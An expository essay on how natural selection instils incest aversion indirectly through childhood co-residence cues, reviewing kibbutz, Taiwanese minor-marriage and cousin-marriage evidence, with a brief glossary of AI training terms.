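# How evolution instils moral dispositions indirectly, and what this says about human value formation

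## What it means for evolution to instil a disposition indirectly

Most people feel little or no sexual interest in the siblings they grew up with, and many recoil at the thought of it. Many societies also forbid sex or marriage between siblings. The usual evolutionary explanation of both facts goes back to the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that growing up together weakens sexual attraction, and that the prohibition grew out of the resulting feeling. This weakening, now called the Westermarck effect, has become a standard example of the idea that natural selection can give people a disposition (a standing tendency to feel or act in a certain way in response to a certain stimulus) without giving them any notion of what the disposition is for.

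Incest avoidance is an influential example in arguments about whether biology can contribute to the social sciences. The philosopher Sesardic collects some testimony on this in *From Genes to Incest Taboos*. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who described himself as a doubter about evolutionary accounts of human affairs, wrote in 1978 that ten years earlier he had thought incest avoidance was entirely cultural, and that only a bigot could still think so.

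Natural selection is the process in which inherited variants that lead to more surviving descendants become more common over the generations. Children whose parents are siblings survive and reproduce less well than other children, so a variant that kept its carriers from having children with a sibling should have spread. But as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) write in *The architecture of human kin detection*, relatedness "cannot be directly observed". Whatever steers people away from their siblings therefore has to rely on cues, which are observable features that went together with kinship in the environments where humans evolved. For example, two children who slept in the same shelter and were fed by the same people for ten years were probably siblings.

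Could each child work out the right cues for itself? Lieberman and colleagues think not. To discover which local features predict kinship, a child would have to check them against a list of its actual kin, and that list is exactly what it lacks. So the core cues, they argue, must come built in. (Other people can tell a child who its brothers are. That is a gap in the argument for a species that talks, though it was no help to ancestors who didn't.)

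### What inbreeding costs

Inbreeding depression is the lower survival and fertility of children whose parents are close relatives. Much of it comes from recessive alleles (an allele is one version of a gene). People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a harmful recessive allele harms only people who inherit it from both parents. Selection therefore removes such alleles very slowly, and they persist at low frequencies.

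Take a couple in which one parent carries one copy of a rare harmful recessive allele and the other carries none. They have a son and a daughter.

- The son has the allele with probability 1/2, and so does the daughter.
- Both have it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- If both have it, a child of theirs gets a copy from each of them with probability 1/4.
- A child of the two siblings therefore has two copies with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

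For first cousins, the carrier is a grandparent they share. The allele has to pass down one more generation on each side, so each cousin has it with probability 1/4 and both have it with probability 1/16. Their child gets two copies with probability 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64.

A risk of 1 in 16 is much higher than the risk if the daughter had a child with a man from outside the family. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand copies of this gene in the wider population is the harmful version. An unrelated man then carries it with a probability of about 1/500, and the risk to a child he has with the daughter is 1/2 × 1/500 × 1/4, or 1 in 4,000. With her brother, the risk is 250 times as high. The same risk applies to each such allele in the family. If the parents carried five different ones between them (also a hypothetical figure), a child of the two siblings would inherit two copies of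 at least one of them with probability 1 − (15/16)⁵, about 28 per cent.

Lieberman and colleagues add a second source of harm, parasites, which do better against genetically similar hosts. They also point out that in species that live long and bear few young, as humans do, the fitness of offspring depends strongly on how closely the parents are related.

Westermarck (1921), in *The History of Human Marriage*, argued from plants and livestock instead. Darwin had watched more than a thousand plants from 57 species grow to maturity and found that the offspring of self-fertilised flowers were generally smaller, weaker and less fertile than those of crossed ones. The breeder John Sebright had mated dogs within the family until strong spaniels became feeble lap-dogs. Other breeders objected that they had kept their best stocks this way for years. Westermarck repeats Alfred Russel Wallace's reply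 that inbreeding had harmed these stocks too, but the breeders had culled the weak and infertile animals as they went.

### The reason for a trait and the mechanism behind it

Inbreeding depression may explain why our species has an aversion to sex with siblings, but a particular woman finds the idea of sex with her brother repellent because she spent her childhood near him. She need not know anything about alleles, and on Westermarck's account she would feel the same if she wanted no children at all.

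Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, insist that evolution is a causal process with no goals. Some of the psychological mechanisms it has produced do pursue goals, but narrow ones, such as keeping warm. Tooby and Cosmides complain that writers on evolution keep confusing these two levels. Selection tends to favour whatever raises fitness (roughly, success at leaving descendants), and because people find it natural to explain things by goals, they easily come to suppose that organisms strive to maximise their fitness.

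They call organisms "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when it does what the trait makes it do, whether or not that still helps it reproduce. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, it is more useful to ask what mechanism makes salt taste good to her than to ask how the salt improves her fitness. One can then ask how that mechanism suited the amount of salt that people in the Pleistocene needed and could find. The wiki entry *adaptation executors*, on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the same point with taste buds. If taste buds adjusted to maximize fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

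Such dispositions are therefore explained mostly by past conditions. Symons (1990) writes in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is "to make a claim about the past", and the claim has to include some description of the environment in which the trait was advantageous. Tooby and Cosmides go further and say that present conditions are irrelevant to the present design of organisms. In their view, when behaviour is still useful, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the respects the mechanism depends on.

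Not every biologist agreed. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that appeals to past advantage are a very weak way to explain present behaviour, and that a biological explanation should identify what the behaviour contributes to reproduction now. His objection seems fair as a worry about evidence, since nobody can observe Pleistocene families directly. But a behaviour's present contribution to reproduction can't explain why people have it, because a gene's effect on reproduction today shows up in later generations and cannot have shaped the people who already carry the gene.

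### Three claims and the rival view

Westermarck's theory is really several claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the rest. Sesardic separated three, and the anthropologist William Durham gave them names:

1. The aversion hypothesis: a sexual aversion tends to develop between people raised together in early childhood.
2. The adaptation hypothesis: this aversion is an evolutionary adaptation, a barrier against inbreeding depression.
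3. The expression hypothesis: the aversion causes the incest taboo, the social rule against sex or marriage between certain relatives.

Westermarck relied mostly on anecdote as evidence for the aversion itself. He asked his Berber teacher, a man from the Great Atlas, whether cousins often married in his tribe, and the teacher asked in reply how anyone could love a girl he had always seen. The headmistress of a mixed school in Finland reported that a youth had said neither he nor his friends would ever think of marrying a schoolfellow. To explain the taboo, Westermarck argued briefly that people who live closely together from childhood are usually near relatives, so their aversion shows itself in custom and law as a ban on sex between near kin.

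Sigmund Freud held nearly the opposite view. He argued that children's earliest sexual impulses are incestuous and that societies have a taboo to suppress a real desire. He drew on the anthropologist James Frazer's argument that no law tells people to keep their hands out of the fire, so a law against something is good evidence that people are inclined to do it. Freud's view prevailed for a long time, and according to Wolf's *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association*, most social scientists and biologists came to side with him against Westermarck. Claude Lévi-Strauss reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought the taboo binds families into a society by obliging men to give their sisters and daughters in marriage to other families, and such a rule would be unnecessary if no man wanted to keep his sister for himself.

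Westermarck drew the opposite conclusion from the law. He argued that a law may stop people from acting on a desire but cannot remove it (he doubted that even the harshest laws against homosexuality had ever done so), yet hardly anybody feels the laws against incest as a restraint. Neither inference looks strong. A law is worth having even if only a handful of people would otherwise offend, so Frazer cannot infer a common desire from the prohibition. And someone who has thoroughly absorbed a taboo may also feel no restraint, in which case the taboo itself explains the missing desire. To make progress, one needs cases where people grew up together but no taboo applies to them, or where the taboo applies to people who grew up apart.

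Sesardic and Durham agree that the aversion hypothesis has the best evidence of the three and that the expression hypothesis is the weakest. Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) challenge both hypotheses. *Interrogating the Westermarck Hypothesis* (2007) objects instead that evolutionary scientists accepted the theory without ever comparing it with rival biological explanations. On that view, the theory at best covers relatives who grew up together, and it doesn't explain why sibling, mother-son and father-daughter incest differ in frequency.

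### What "indirectly" means

Selection instils a disposition directly if the organism comes to represent the outcome that selection favoured, and acts on that representation. It does so indirectly if selection for the outcome works by installing a reward, a learning bias or a response to a cue, and the organism does not represent the outcome at all.

In the case of siblings, a direct disposition would be something like an inborn wish not to have children with close kin. A person with that wish would use any available evidence to decide whom it covered, such as a mother's word, a birth certificate or a DNA test, and their reluctance would change with new evidence. An indirect disposition ties the reluctance to a cue, so a DNA test would not change it.

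Sesardic gives a plausible explanation of why selection would produce the indirect kind of disposition. "Sibling" is a fairly complicated social category, so a genetically produced aversion is unlikely to attach to it. "Someone who was around when I was small" is much simpler, and through most of human history it applied to nearly the same people. Selection can only work on variants that happen to arise, and a variant that links early familiarity to low attraction is presumably a smaller change than one that builds the concept of a sibling and attaches a feeling to it.

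Indirectness comes in degrees. Lieberman and colleagues propose that the mind computes a kinship index, an internal estimate of relatedness, for each familiar person. If they are right, something in the brain does represent kinship. The disposition still counts as indirect on the definition above, because the index is calculated from cues that selection fixed, and the calculation doesn't include healthier grandchildren.

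A response to a cue is only one way genes can shape a disposition without specifying its purpose. It helps to distinguish this way from some related ones.

- With a *response to a cue*, the link from stimulus to feeling comes built in, and experience supplies only the particular people or things that the feeling attaches to.
- A *built-in reward* fixes what feels good and leaves learning to find the behaviour that gets it. No child is born knowing about biscuit tins. Sweetness is rewarding from the start, and the child finds the tin.
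- A *bias in attention or learning* makes some lessons easy. Many psychologists explain the common fears of snakes and spiders this way: children notice such animals quickly, and one fright, or a parent's frightened face, teaches them a fear that they would be slow to learn about flowers. A child who never has the lesson may never have the fear.
- *Imprinting* is rapid learning in a short period early in life, which settles on a particular object and is hard to undo. A newly hatched chick follows the first suitable moving thing it sees. That is normally the hen, but if a person is there instead, the chick will trail after the person.
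- In *cultural transmission* the content comes from other people, and genes contribute little beyond a general ability to learn from them. Somebody who won't marry a cousin because her church forbids it may have no special feeling about cousins whatever. Rules of this kind can move fast. Westermarck noted that European marriage prohibitions had changed greatly within a few centuries, in spite of the Church's sanction.

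The Westermarck effect, if it is real, is a response to a cue and somewhat resembles imprinting. Some writers call it reverse sexual imprinting because early exposure to someone reduces later attraction to them. Researchers disagree about whether the exposure must happen within a fixed period of early childhood.

### A rule that fires when it no longer pays

An example with invented numbers shows how a cue can be worth obeying and still go wrong. Measure costs in surviving children. Suppose that pairing with a sibling costs a person 2 surviving children on average, compared with pairing with somebody else, and that ruling out an unrelated companion costs 0.5, since another partner isn't always easy to find. Let *p* be the chance that a companion who shows a given cue is a sibling. Avoiding such companions pays on average when

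*p* × cost of inbreeding > (1 − *p*) × cost of a lost mate

With these numbers, the condition is 2*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), which holds whenever *p* is above 0.2. The cue can therefore be quite unreliable. When inbreeding does four times as much harm as losing a mate, it is worth shunning everybody who shows the cue even if three in four of them are unrelated. The threshold depends on circumstances, though. In a tiny band with very few possible partners, the harm from losing a mate might be 3 instead of 0.5, and *p* would then have to exceed 0.6.

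Nobody does this sum, consciously or otherwise. It describes which inherited variants gain ground over many generations. What a successful variant leaves behind in the individual is just the link from cue to aversion, with no record of *p* and no means of updating it. Suppose that the cue is a shared childhood:

| Companion | *p* | Loss avoided, *p* × 2 | Loss incurred, (1 − *p*) × 0.5 | Does avoidance pay? | Does the aversion arise? |
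|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised together in an ancestral camp | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Met as an adult in an ancestral camp | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.49 | No | No |
| Unrelated, raised together in a children's home | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Full sibling, raised in another family | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |

In the children's home, *p* has fallen to zero, but the rule still fires because its cue is fully present. Each firing means half a surviving child fewer and prevents nothing. If everybody grew up in such homes for thousands of generations, variants without the link would become more common and the aversion would fade, but a few decades is too short to make a noticeable difference.

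### Two tests

The children's home and the separated siblings illustrate Sesardic's two tests of whether an aversion is indirect. People who grew up together should feel the aversion even if they are unrelated, and siblings who grew up apart should not feel it. If the aversion tracked kinship itself, both results would be reversed. The best-known evidence for the first prediction comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up in shared peer groups, and from Taiwanese families who adopted a small girl as a future wife for their son.

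Clean versions of these tests are hard to find. The unrelated companions have to live in a society that doesn't forbid relationships between them, because otherwise, as Sesardic notes, the taboo might cause the aversion. For the same reason, the separated siblings must not know they are related when they meet. Reported cases are also skewed towards attraction, because newspapers cover brothers and sisters who fall in love before discovering they are related, while those who meet and feel nothing may never find out.

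If siblings raised apart were somewhat less attracted to each other than strangers are, some further cue would have to be at work. The model of Lieberman and colleagues allows for two candidates, facial resemblance and a family of immune-system genes. The aversion would still be indirect, because it would depend on a cue to kinship.

Passing both tests would support the aversion hypothesis much more than the adaptation hypothesis. The sexologist Havelock Ellis thought that habit alone was enough, because years of seeing, hearing and touching the same person make those stimuli less arousing. He found a special instinct as implausible as an instinct against eating the apples in one's own orchard. Habit would also reduce attraction between unrelated housemates and leave separated siblings free to attract each other, so Ellis's and Westermarck's accounts predict the same results on both tests.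 Telling them apart requires evidence of something that habit would not produce, such as a special sensitivity to the sight of one's own mother caring for a newborn, or a feeling stronger than boredom.

### From indifference to a prohibition

Westermarck addressed the point about boredom in his reply to Ellis, who had described the missing attraction as "a merely negative phenomenon". He argued that sexual indifference alone could not explain a prohibition. He thought people are indifferent to housemates most of the time, but feel a positive aversion when they think of sex with them. Writers on incest easily conflate these two states and some others, so each needs a definition.

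*Indifference* is the absence of desire. *Aversion* is an active inclination to avoid something, and a person may notice it only when the occasion or the thought comes up. Two of Westermarck's animal stories happen to illustrate the difference. The anthropologist Seligman kept about half a dozen mallard drakes that paid each other no particular attention, and when he put two strange drakes into the pen the residents overwhelmed them with sexual advances. That sounds like indifference between the old companions. A dog breeder, G. W. Harris, wrote that bitches very often refuse the males they grew up with, while the males show no aversion to the bitches. Refusal is more than a lack of interest. (Both are single reports from people who were not running an experiment.)

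*Disgust* is a form of aversion, a bodily recoil close to nausea. A *moral judgement* is a verdict that an act is wrong, and it applies to other people's conduct as well as one's own. People can find something disgusting to do but think it all right for others, as many do with eating snails. Lieberman and colleagues measured disgust and moral judgement separately, asking people how disgusted they were when they imagined sexual acts with their own sibling and how morally wrong they thought sex was between a brother and sister in another family. But they treated the moral answers as an unobtrusive measure of personal aversion, which assumes a link between feeling and judgement that other scholars dispute.

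A *social rule* is a fact about a group. It carries penalties, or at least disapproval, and binds even members who have no feelings either way. It can also apply to people who did not grow up together. Westermarck describes clans whose members may not marry each other even when they live in different tribes and have never met. He explains this by association. The rule attaches to kinship because kin normally live together, and a shared name comes to stand for kinship, so the prohibition extends to people who share the name.

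Each step from a private feeling to a public rule therefore needs its own explanation, and two of the steps face well-known objections. What the philosopher Bernard Williams called the representation problem is that the aversion applies to childhood companions, while the taboo applies to siblings. Arthur Wolf's moralization problem is that the aversion concerns one's own conduct, while the taboo concerns everyone's.

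### Terms from the training of AI systems

Some writers compare natural selection with the training of AI systems, using a few technical terms. Current systems are mostly neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on their *parameters*, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts. The *training objective* is the quantity that those adjustments improve. For a language model, *pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the model into something like an assistant, partly through examples of good answers and often through reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, the system produces an answer or an action, the result earns a *reward*, and the parameters shift to make well-rewarded behaviour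 more likely. A reward in this sense is a signal that strengthens whatever produced it. Animals have rewards too, such as a sweet taste. The system that receives the signal may or may not represent it or aim at it.

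## Unrelated children raised together, and siblings raised apart

### Marriages between kibbutz peers

Israeli kibbutzim are rural communities that own property in common, and until the early 1980s most of them also raised their children in common. From birth, children lived in a children's house with a caregiver and typically about 15 peers of the same age. They saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon, then returned to the children's house to sleep. If Westermarck was right, these unrelated boys and girls should have grown up about as sexually uninterested in each other as brothers and sisters are.

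The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined the marriage records of 2,769 couples from 211 kibbutzim, almost the entire second generation. He found only 14 couples in which both spouses came from the same peer group. He calculated that there should have been some 110, or about 4 per cent of marriages. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, report that he attributed the shortfall to "negative imprinting", a process he thought was complete by the age of six.

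The six-year limit rests on those 14 couples. According to Shor and Simchai, none of them had been together *throughout* their first six years. Popular accounts often overstate this by saying that none had been together at any time in those years. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, re-examined Shepher's table and found that eight of the couples had joined the same group only after age six, and twelve only after age three. So four couples came together between three and six, and two before three. On Shor and Simchai's account, those two must have spent part of their first six years apart.

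Luo points out that the same table could equally support a limit at three. Fourteen couples are too few to decide between three and six. *Sociobiological Explanations of Incest Avoidance* (1990), a review by the anthropologist Leavitt, found that the research did not justify the firm conclusions people drew from it. Leavitt also noted that Shepher had fitted the limit at six to his results rather than predicting it.

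The figure of 110 is a larger problem. Shor (2015) reports in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data in 1985 and found that peers had married each other about as often as expected, given the other partners available. Fessler and Navarrete explain in *Third-party attitudes toward sibling incest* why the expected number is so low. The nurseries grouped children by age, whereas people tend to marry someone older or younger than themselves, and compulsory military service then introduced everyone to many new people.

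Invented numbers show how quickly the expected figure shrinks. Suppose that a woman had seven men in her peer group and knew 500 eligible men by the time she married. If each was equally likely to become her husband, 1.4 per cent of women would marry a peer, which makes about 39 couples in Shepher's total. If she was also only half as likely to choose a man her own age as an older man, the figure would drop to about 19, and 14 would no longer be surprising. Hartung's objection leaves open whether kibbutz peers found each other attractive, but it means that the marriage count can't rule out attraction between them.

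Shepher also claimed that nobody discouraged marriages between peers, and that parents even preferred them. This matters because the kibbutz is a useful test only if no taboo covered the peer group. According to Shor and Simchai, his evidence was a single joke by a parent. Other researchers who studied kibbutz children in the 1950s and 1960s reported that relationships between peers were discouraged. Rabin wrote in 1965 that strict sexual taboos applied mainly to members of the same peer group and were similar to those between brother and sister. Talmon described a group loyalty that discouraged exclusive friendships and love affairs of any kind. If she was right, peers could have avoided pairing off without feeling any aversion or thinking of each other as siblings.

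### What the peers themselves reported

Marriage records are a poor guide to feelings, so in 2006 Shor and Simchai interviewed 32 men and 28 women from 22 kibbutzim, all of whom had spent at least their first six years in the communal system. The interviewees rated their feelings towards peers they had grown up with on a five-point scale from strong aversion to strong attraction. A third reported strong attraction to at least one peer, another 20 per cent reported moderate attraction, and 43.3 per cent were indifferent. Only two people, both women, described aversion.

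Men and women differed a great deal. Three-quarters of the men had felt attracted to somebody in their group, against fewer than a third of the women, many of whom said that boys of their own age had seemed immature. Hardly anyone of either sex had acted on the attraction. Half of all the interviewees mentioned the unity of the group as a reason for staying away from peers or not being drawn to them, and people from close-knit groups were far less likely to report attraction. (Shor and Simchai estimate that the odds of attraction were roughly 80 to 110 times as high in loose groups as in close-knit ones. With 60 people and several predictors in the model, a number of that size isn't to be taken literally.)

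These results clearly rule out the idea that a shared childhood abolishes attraction. They are much less informative about whether it *reduces* attraction, because being attracted to one peer was enough to count. The interviewees had grown up with about six peers of the opposite sex on average. If each of the six had an independent 12 per cent chance of being attractive to a given person, then 1 − 0.88⁶, or 54 per cent of people, would be attracted to at least one, which is almost exactly what Shor and Simchai found. If the chance for an ordinary acquaintance were 30 per cent (nobody measured it), the same calculation would give 88 per cent. Most people could therefore feel some attraction even if growing up together greatly reduced it. Interviewees with moderate attraction often described it as weaker than what they felt for people from other groups, while about ten, mostly younger men,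 said there was no difference.

The near absence of aversion also depends on how Shor and Simchai explained the word "aversion" in the interviews. Their example was how people often feel at the thought of sex with a sibling. Someone who found the thought of sex with a peer mildly unpleasant, but far less so than sex with a brother, might reasonably have chosen "indifferent". But most of the people who chose it went on to say that the thought of attraction to a peer did not repel them, so the simplest reading is that they were indifferent.

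Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell argued in a 2012 comment that the interviews actually support Westermarck. By the 1970s it had become common for children to sleep at home, so they thought many of the younger interviewees had a diluted upbringing, which they called "kibbutz lite". The older interviewees had grown up in the full communal system, so the aversion would have formed as predicted, which would explain why they reported less attraction.

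Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answered that they had excluded people who slept at home. Everyone in the sample had lived in the communal system until at least age six, and most had stayed in it throughout childhood. They attributed the difference between generations to the sexual conservatism of the kibbutzim before the 1970s, which taught people not to feel or mention sexual attraction. Their answer refutes the claim about upbringing but doesn't settle what explains the age difference, because the older interviewees had both a stricter kibbutz and a closer group. Even the older interviewees, though, described indifference rather than aversion. Shor and Simchai also do not deny that growing up together affects attraction, and they say habituation very likely plays a part.

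Shor's 2015 paper tries to reconcile the interviews with Lieberman and Lobel's survey of kibbutz-raised adults, which seemed to find mild aversion among men. He argues that the two studies measured different things. In the interviews, a person counted as attracted if one peer had ever appealed to them, mostly in their youth, while the survey averaged each person's present feelings over all peers. A man who once liked one girl out of six, and has since married someone else, would count as attracted in the interviews and slightly averse in the survey. This seems right, and it removes most of the apparent contradiction. Shor also says that the kibbutzim refute Westermarck, but they refute only the strong version of his hypothesis, in which childhood closeness is enough by itself to secure aversion. They don't refute a weaker version, in which closeness lowers attraction on average.

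### Taiwan's minor marriages

In much of China, including Taiwan, families had two ways to find a wife for a son. In what the anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls a *major marriage*, a young woman moved in with a husband she usually hadn't met before the wedding. In a *minor marriage*, the family adopted a small girl, often a baby, and raised her as the boy's future wife. Mothers often gave away their own infant daughters and nursed the adopted girls instead. When Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty had married this way. Opportunity can't account for the evidence from these marriages, as it can for the kibbutz figures, because the families arranged the matches and the couples did marry.

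The records are also unusually good, because the Japanese colonial government required households to report every birth, adoption, marriage and divorce within ten days. Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, sums up what he found in upwards of 20,000 reconstructed marriages. Women adopted at an early age had a fertility rate 40 per cent lower than women in major marriages, and they were three times as likely to divorce. He also collected the accounts of relatives and neighbours about 551 women. By those accounts, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to seek sex outside the marriage. (Neighbours may gossip more readily about some marriages than others, so this is the weakest of the three results.)

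He then compared minor marriages with each other, which avoids many of the differences between the two kinds of wedding. The table below gives some of his figures. The middle column shows births per thousand years of marriage between the ages of 15 and 45. The last column shows Wolf's combined index, which subtracts five births for every divorce, as a rough estimate of the children a divorced woman would have had if she had stayed.

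| Wife's age when she joined the family | Fertility rate | Combined fertility and divorce index |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 1 | 197 | 134 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 5 | 225 | 184 |
| 7 | 253 | 218 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

The younger the girl was when she arrived, the fewer children the couple had. Girls adopted as babies had about a third fewer births per year of marriage than girls who arrived at twelve.

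This could reflect aversion or only weaker desire. Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so some sexual interest, or at least willingness, must have remained. The divorces suggest something stronger than indifference in a minority of couples, because divorce was seen as a disgrace, almost as polluting, and couples who were merely bored with each other had strong reasons to avoid it. But registers don't record why couples divorced, and a wife may want to leave her husband or his family for reasons unrelated to sex.

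The best-known objection is that adoptive families often treated these girls badly, so a wife might have resented the whole household, including the favoured son she had to marry. A girl adopted as a baby had endured more years of bad treatment, so resentment could produce the same trend with age at adoption as aversion would. Fessler and Navarrete report Wolf's answer that women in such a patriarchal society lacked the options, and perhaps even the self-concept, to resist. They do not accept this, citing Wolf's later work, which credits Taiwanese women with considerable agency. His answer also fits poorly with his divorce figures, since the divorces show that someone in these marriages was able to act on unhappiness.

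Wolf's data on husbands' ages provide a better reply. Among girls adopted as babies, fertility stayed between 179 and 191 when the husband was one to seven years older, but jumped to 238 when he was eight years older. Wolf's explanation is that an eight-year-old boy was already at school when the baby arrived, so the two never played together the way children close in age do. Resentment doesn't predict this jump, because a baby girl in a harsh household would have suffered much the same whether the boy was five or eight.

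The jump is based on 1,140 years of marriage, which produced about 270 births, compared with about 210 expected at the rate for smaller age gaps. Chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The effect of a shared childhood seems to shrink at this point but not vanish, since fertility was only a little above 200 at gaps of nine and ten years. At gaps of eleven years or more it fell to 169 or below, which Wolf's theory does not predict. He sets those figures aside because they come from so few marriages.

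Dwight Read raised another objection in 2014, which Shor takes up. According to Read, families raised the two children as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time the marriage was to begin. If so, the children had spent years learning that the other was forbidden, and the incest taboo may explain their reluctance. Wolf disagrees about what the children knew, describing girls whom the family raised as daughters-in-law from the start. Read's version could explain why early adoption mattered, since a girl who arrives at nine knows that she is not a sister. But like the resentment explanation, it has trouble accounting for the older husbands, because a sister is forbidden to a brother of any age.

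Wolf also used the registers to settle a disagreement between Westermarck and Havelock Ellis, who had suspected that the inhibition was stronger in women. He concluded that men and women are equally sensitive, and that the effect depends on the younger partner's age when they meet. When the wife was younger, her age at adoption predicted fertility and her husband's age hardly did. This would also fit Ellis's view, but some families adopted a girl before they had a son, hoping that her presence would bring one. In those marriages the boy was a baby and the girl a small child when they met, and the fertility rate was almost as low as when the wife was younger, 193 against 180.

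### Whether there is a sensitive period

Shepher thought the effect depended on the first six years of life. Wolf, in his final version, held that living and playing together at any time before age ten reduces attraction, especially in couples who meet before age three. Other researchers deny that any such period exists and think that every year together adds to the effect.

These views are hard to tell apart in Taiwan, because a girl who arrived two years earlier also spent two more years with the boy. A sensitive period would show up only as a bend in the line, with each early year making more difference than each later one. The fertility figures have such a bend. The rate rises by about 15 for each year of delay between arrival as a baby and arrival at three, and by about 6 a year between three and nine. The bend almost disappears in the combined index, where the corresponding figures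 are 15 and 13.5. Wolf reads the index as showing that the first two years are critical, and the slope is a little steeper there, at about 18 a year, but this looks more like a gradual weakening of the effect than a sudden end to it.

A bend at age three would fit some things psychologists know about small children. Wolf mentions Eleanor Maccoby's finding that children begin to drift into same-sex groups in their third year, so a boy and girl who meet later may just play together less. He also mentions John Bowlby's work on attachment, the tendency of infants to cling to and seek out particular people, which peaks in the second and third years. Wolf himself proposes that a small girl attached herself to the older boy, that he responded by looking after her, and that such a bond is inherently asexual. On either account, a particular kind of contact falls off at age three, so a separate timing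 mechanism for sexual imprinting isn't needed to explain the bend.

Surveys of real siblings have produced mixed results. If aversion to incest depends on early exposure, siblings close in age should be the most averse, since they share more of their early years. Luo reports that Fessler and Navarrete found this pattern among Californian students, but only in men. Luo's own study used 322 students at a university in Wuhan, each with only one sibling, of the opposite sex. They read a story about an adult brother and sister in a sexual relationship and rated how disgusting it was and how uncomfortable they would feel around the couple. The two ratings together gave a score of up to 14.

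Luo split the students by sex and by whether they had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth, as most older children do. The age difference did not matter in three of the four groups, but it mattered considerably in the fourth, which consisted of 75 men, most of whom had an older sister. Those within three years of their sister scored 9.85 on average, and the others scored 7.15. Siblings close in age also share a home for longer, which could explain part of the gap, but the association remained after Luo allowed for years of living together.

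Luo had predicted that only this group would show an effect, reasoning that people who have seen their mother care for the newborn already have a better cue, and that women without that cue are sensitive enough at any age. The prediction makes the result more credible than a chance finding in one of four subgroups, but it still rests on a one-tailed test in a single subgroup. The study also had no students who were apart from their sibling in the first three years, so it used the age difference as a substitute for that comparison. It measured reactions to other people's conduct, which are not direct evidence about attraction.

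The number of years children spend together, or the amount of close contact they have, probably matters, and early years may matter more. The evidence for a sharp boundary at three, six or any other age is poor.

### Cousins who may have shared a childhood

Many societies approve of marriage between cousins, and some of those cousins grow up in close contact. In the 1970s the anthropologist Justine McCabe studied a Lebanese village in which men often married the daughter of their father's brother. These marriages produced 23 per cent fewer children than others and were four times as likely to end in divorce. The pattern resembles the Taiwanese one, though these wives had not been adopted into the family as girls of low standing.

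However, Fessler and Navarrete note that McCabe did not record which couples had grown up close together. She inferred it from the fact that adult brothers often lived near each other. Accounts of her comparison group also differ. Fessler and Navarrete say it was other kinds of cousin marriage, while Shor and Simchai say it was all other marriages. If it included unrelated couples, some of the difference might come from family circumstances or from relatedness itself.

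Walter and Buyske (2003) surveyed young Moroccans about childhood contact and found that women were less attracted to the idea of marrying a man they had seen daily during their first seven years. Men showed no such effect. Women, however, rated a man as a more desirable husband if they had seen him daily during their second seven years. Walter and Buyske suggested that daily contact counts as being raised together only in the first seven years, but Fessler and Navarrete reply that nothing in the data supports this. The early result for women fits Westermarck's hypothesis, but nobody has tested an explanation for the other results.

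Researchers disagree about whether marriage among the Karo Batak of Sumatra shows that cousins raised together lack desire for each other. By custom a Karo man may marry his mother's brother's daughter, and one ethnographer describes such a match as among the most desirable, yet only 3.5 per cent of marriages are of this type. Kushnick and Fessler (2012), in *Misconstruals Miss the Mark*, take the rarity as a sign that cousins who grow up together don't want each other. Their critics, Fadwa El Guindi and Dwight Read, say that chance would produce the same 3.5 per cent. Both sides cite the same computer simulation, which predicts a rate of 25 to 30 per cent if a society prefers such marriages and 1 to 2 per cent if it has no preference. El Guindi and Read roughly double the lower figure to include second cousins. Kushnick and Fessler reply that the Karo clearly do prefer such marriages, so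 the expected rate is much higher.

The marriage rate seems unlikely to settle this, because a weak preference with no aversion would also give a rate slightly above chance. Researchers would need to know, for each couple, whether the cousins had shared a household and how they felt about each other.

El Guindi and Read also cite Arab societies in which cousins live near each other, meet every day and form stable marriages. Kushnick and Fessler answer that seeing someone every day is not the same as growing up together. They add that, according to Joseph Henrich, first cousins often married among the Chaldeans he and Natalie Henrich studied, but none of the couples had been raised together. The distinction is reasonable, but it also applies to McCabe's Lebanese case, which supports Westermarck only if living near each other counts as growing up together. Defenders of the hypothesis have to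 apply the same standard to neighbouring cousins whether their marriages fail or succeed.

### Siblings who grew up apart

If closeness in childhood produces the aversion, siblings who grew up without it should lack the aversion. Kibbutz siblings are a partial test. A brother and sister usually lived in different children's houses and saw less of each other than of their own peers. They also rarely saw their mother look after the other as a baby. But they were much more averse to sex with a sibling than with a peer, which hours of contact can't explain. Shor takes this as evidence for the power of the incest taboo, which applied in the kibbutz as it did elsewhere. He allows that some cue from the mother, such as a trace of her smell after breastfeeding, might also have contributed.

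These siblings all knew that they were siblings, so the taboo covered them. The taboo also applies in other evidence for active aversion rather than indifference. When Fessler and Navarrete asked students to imagine sex with a close relative, most reported disgust so strong that the scale could no longer distinguish between students with different childhoods. But the students were responding to one of the most forbidden acts in their culture, and may have wanted to look normal. The source of the strong aversion people report is therefore uncertain when the taboo applies. The source is clearer in cases where the taboo is weak or absent, but the figures from those cases mostly show reduced desire.

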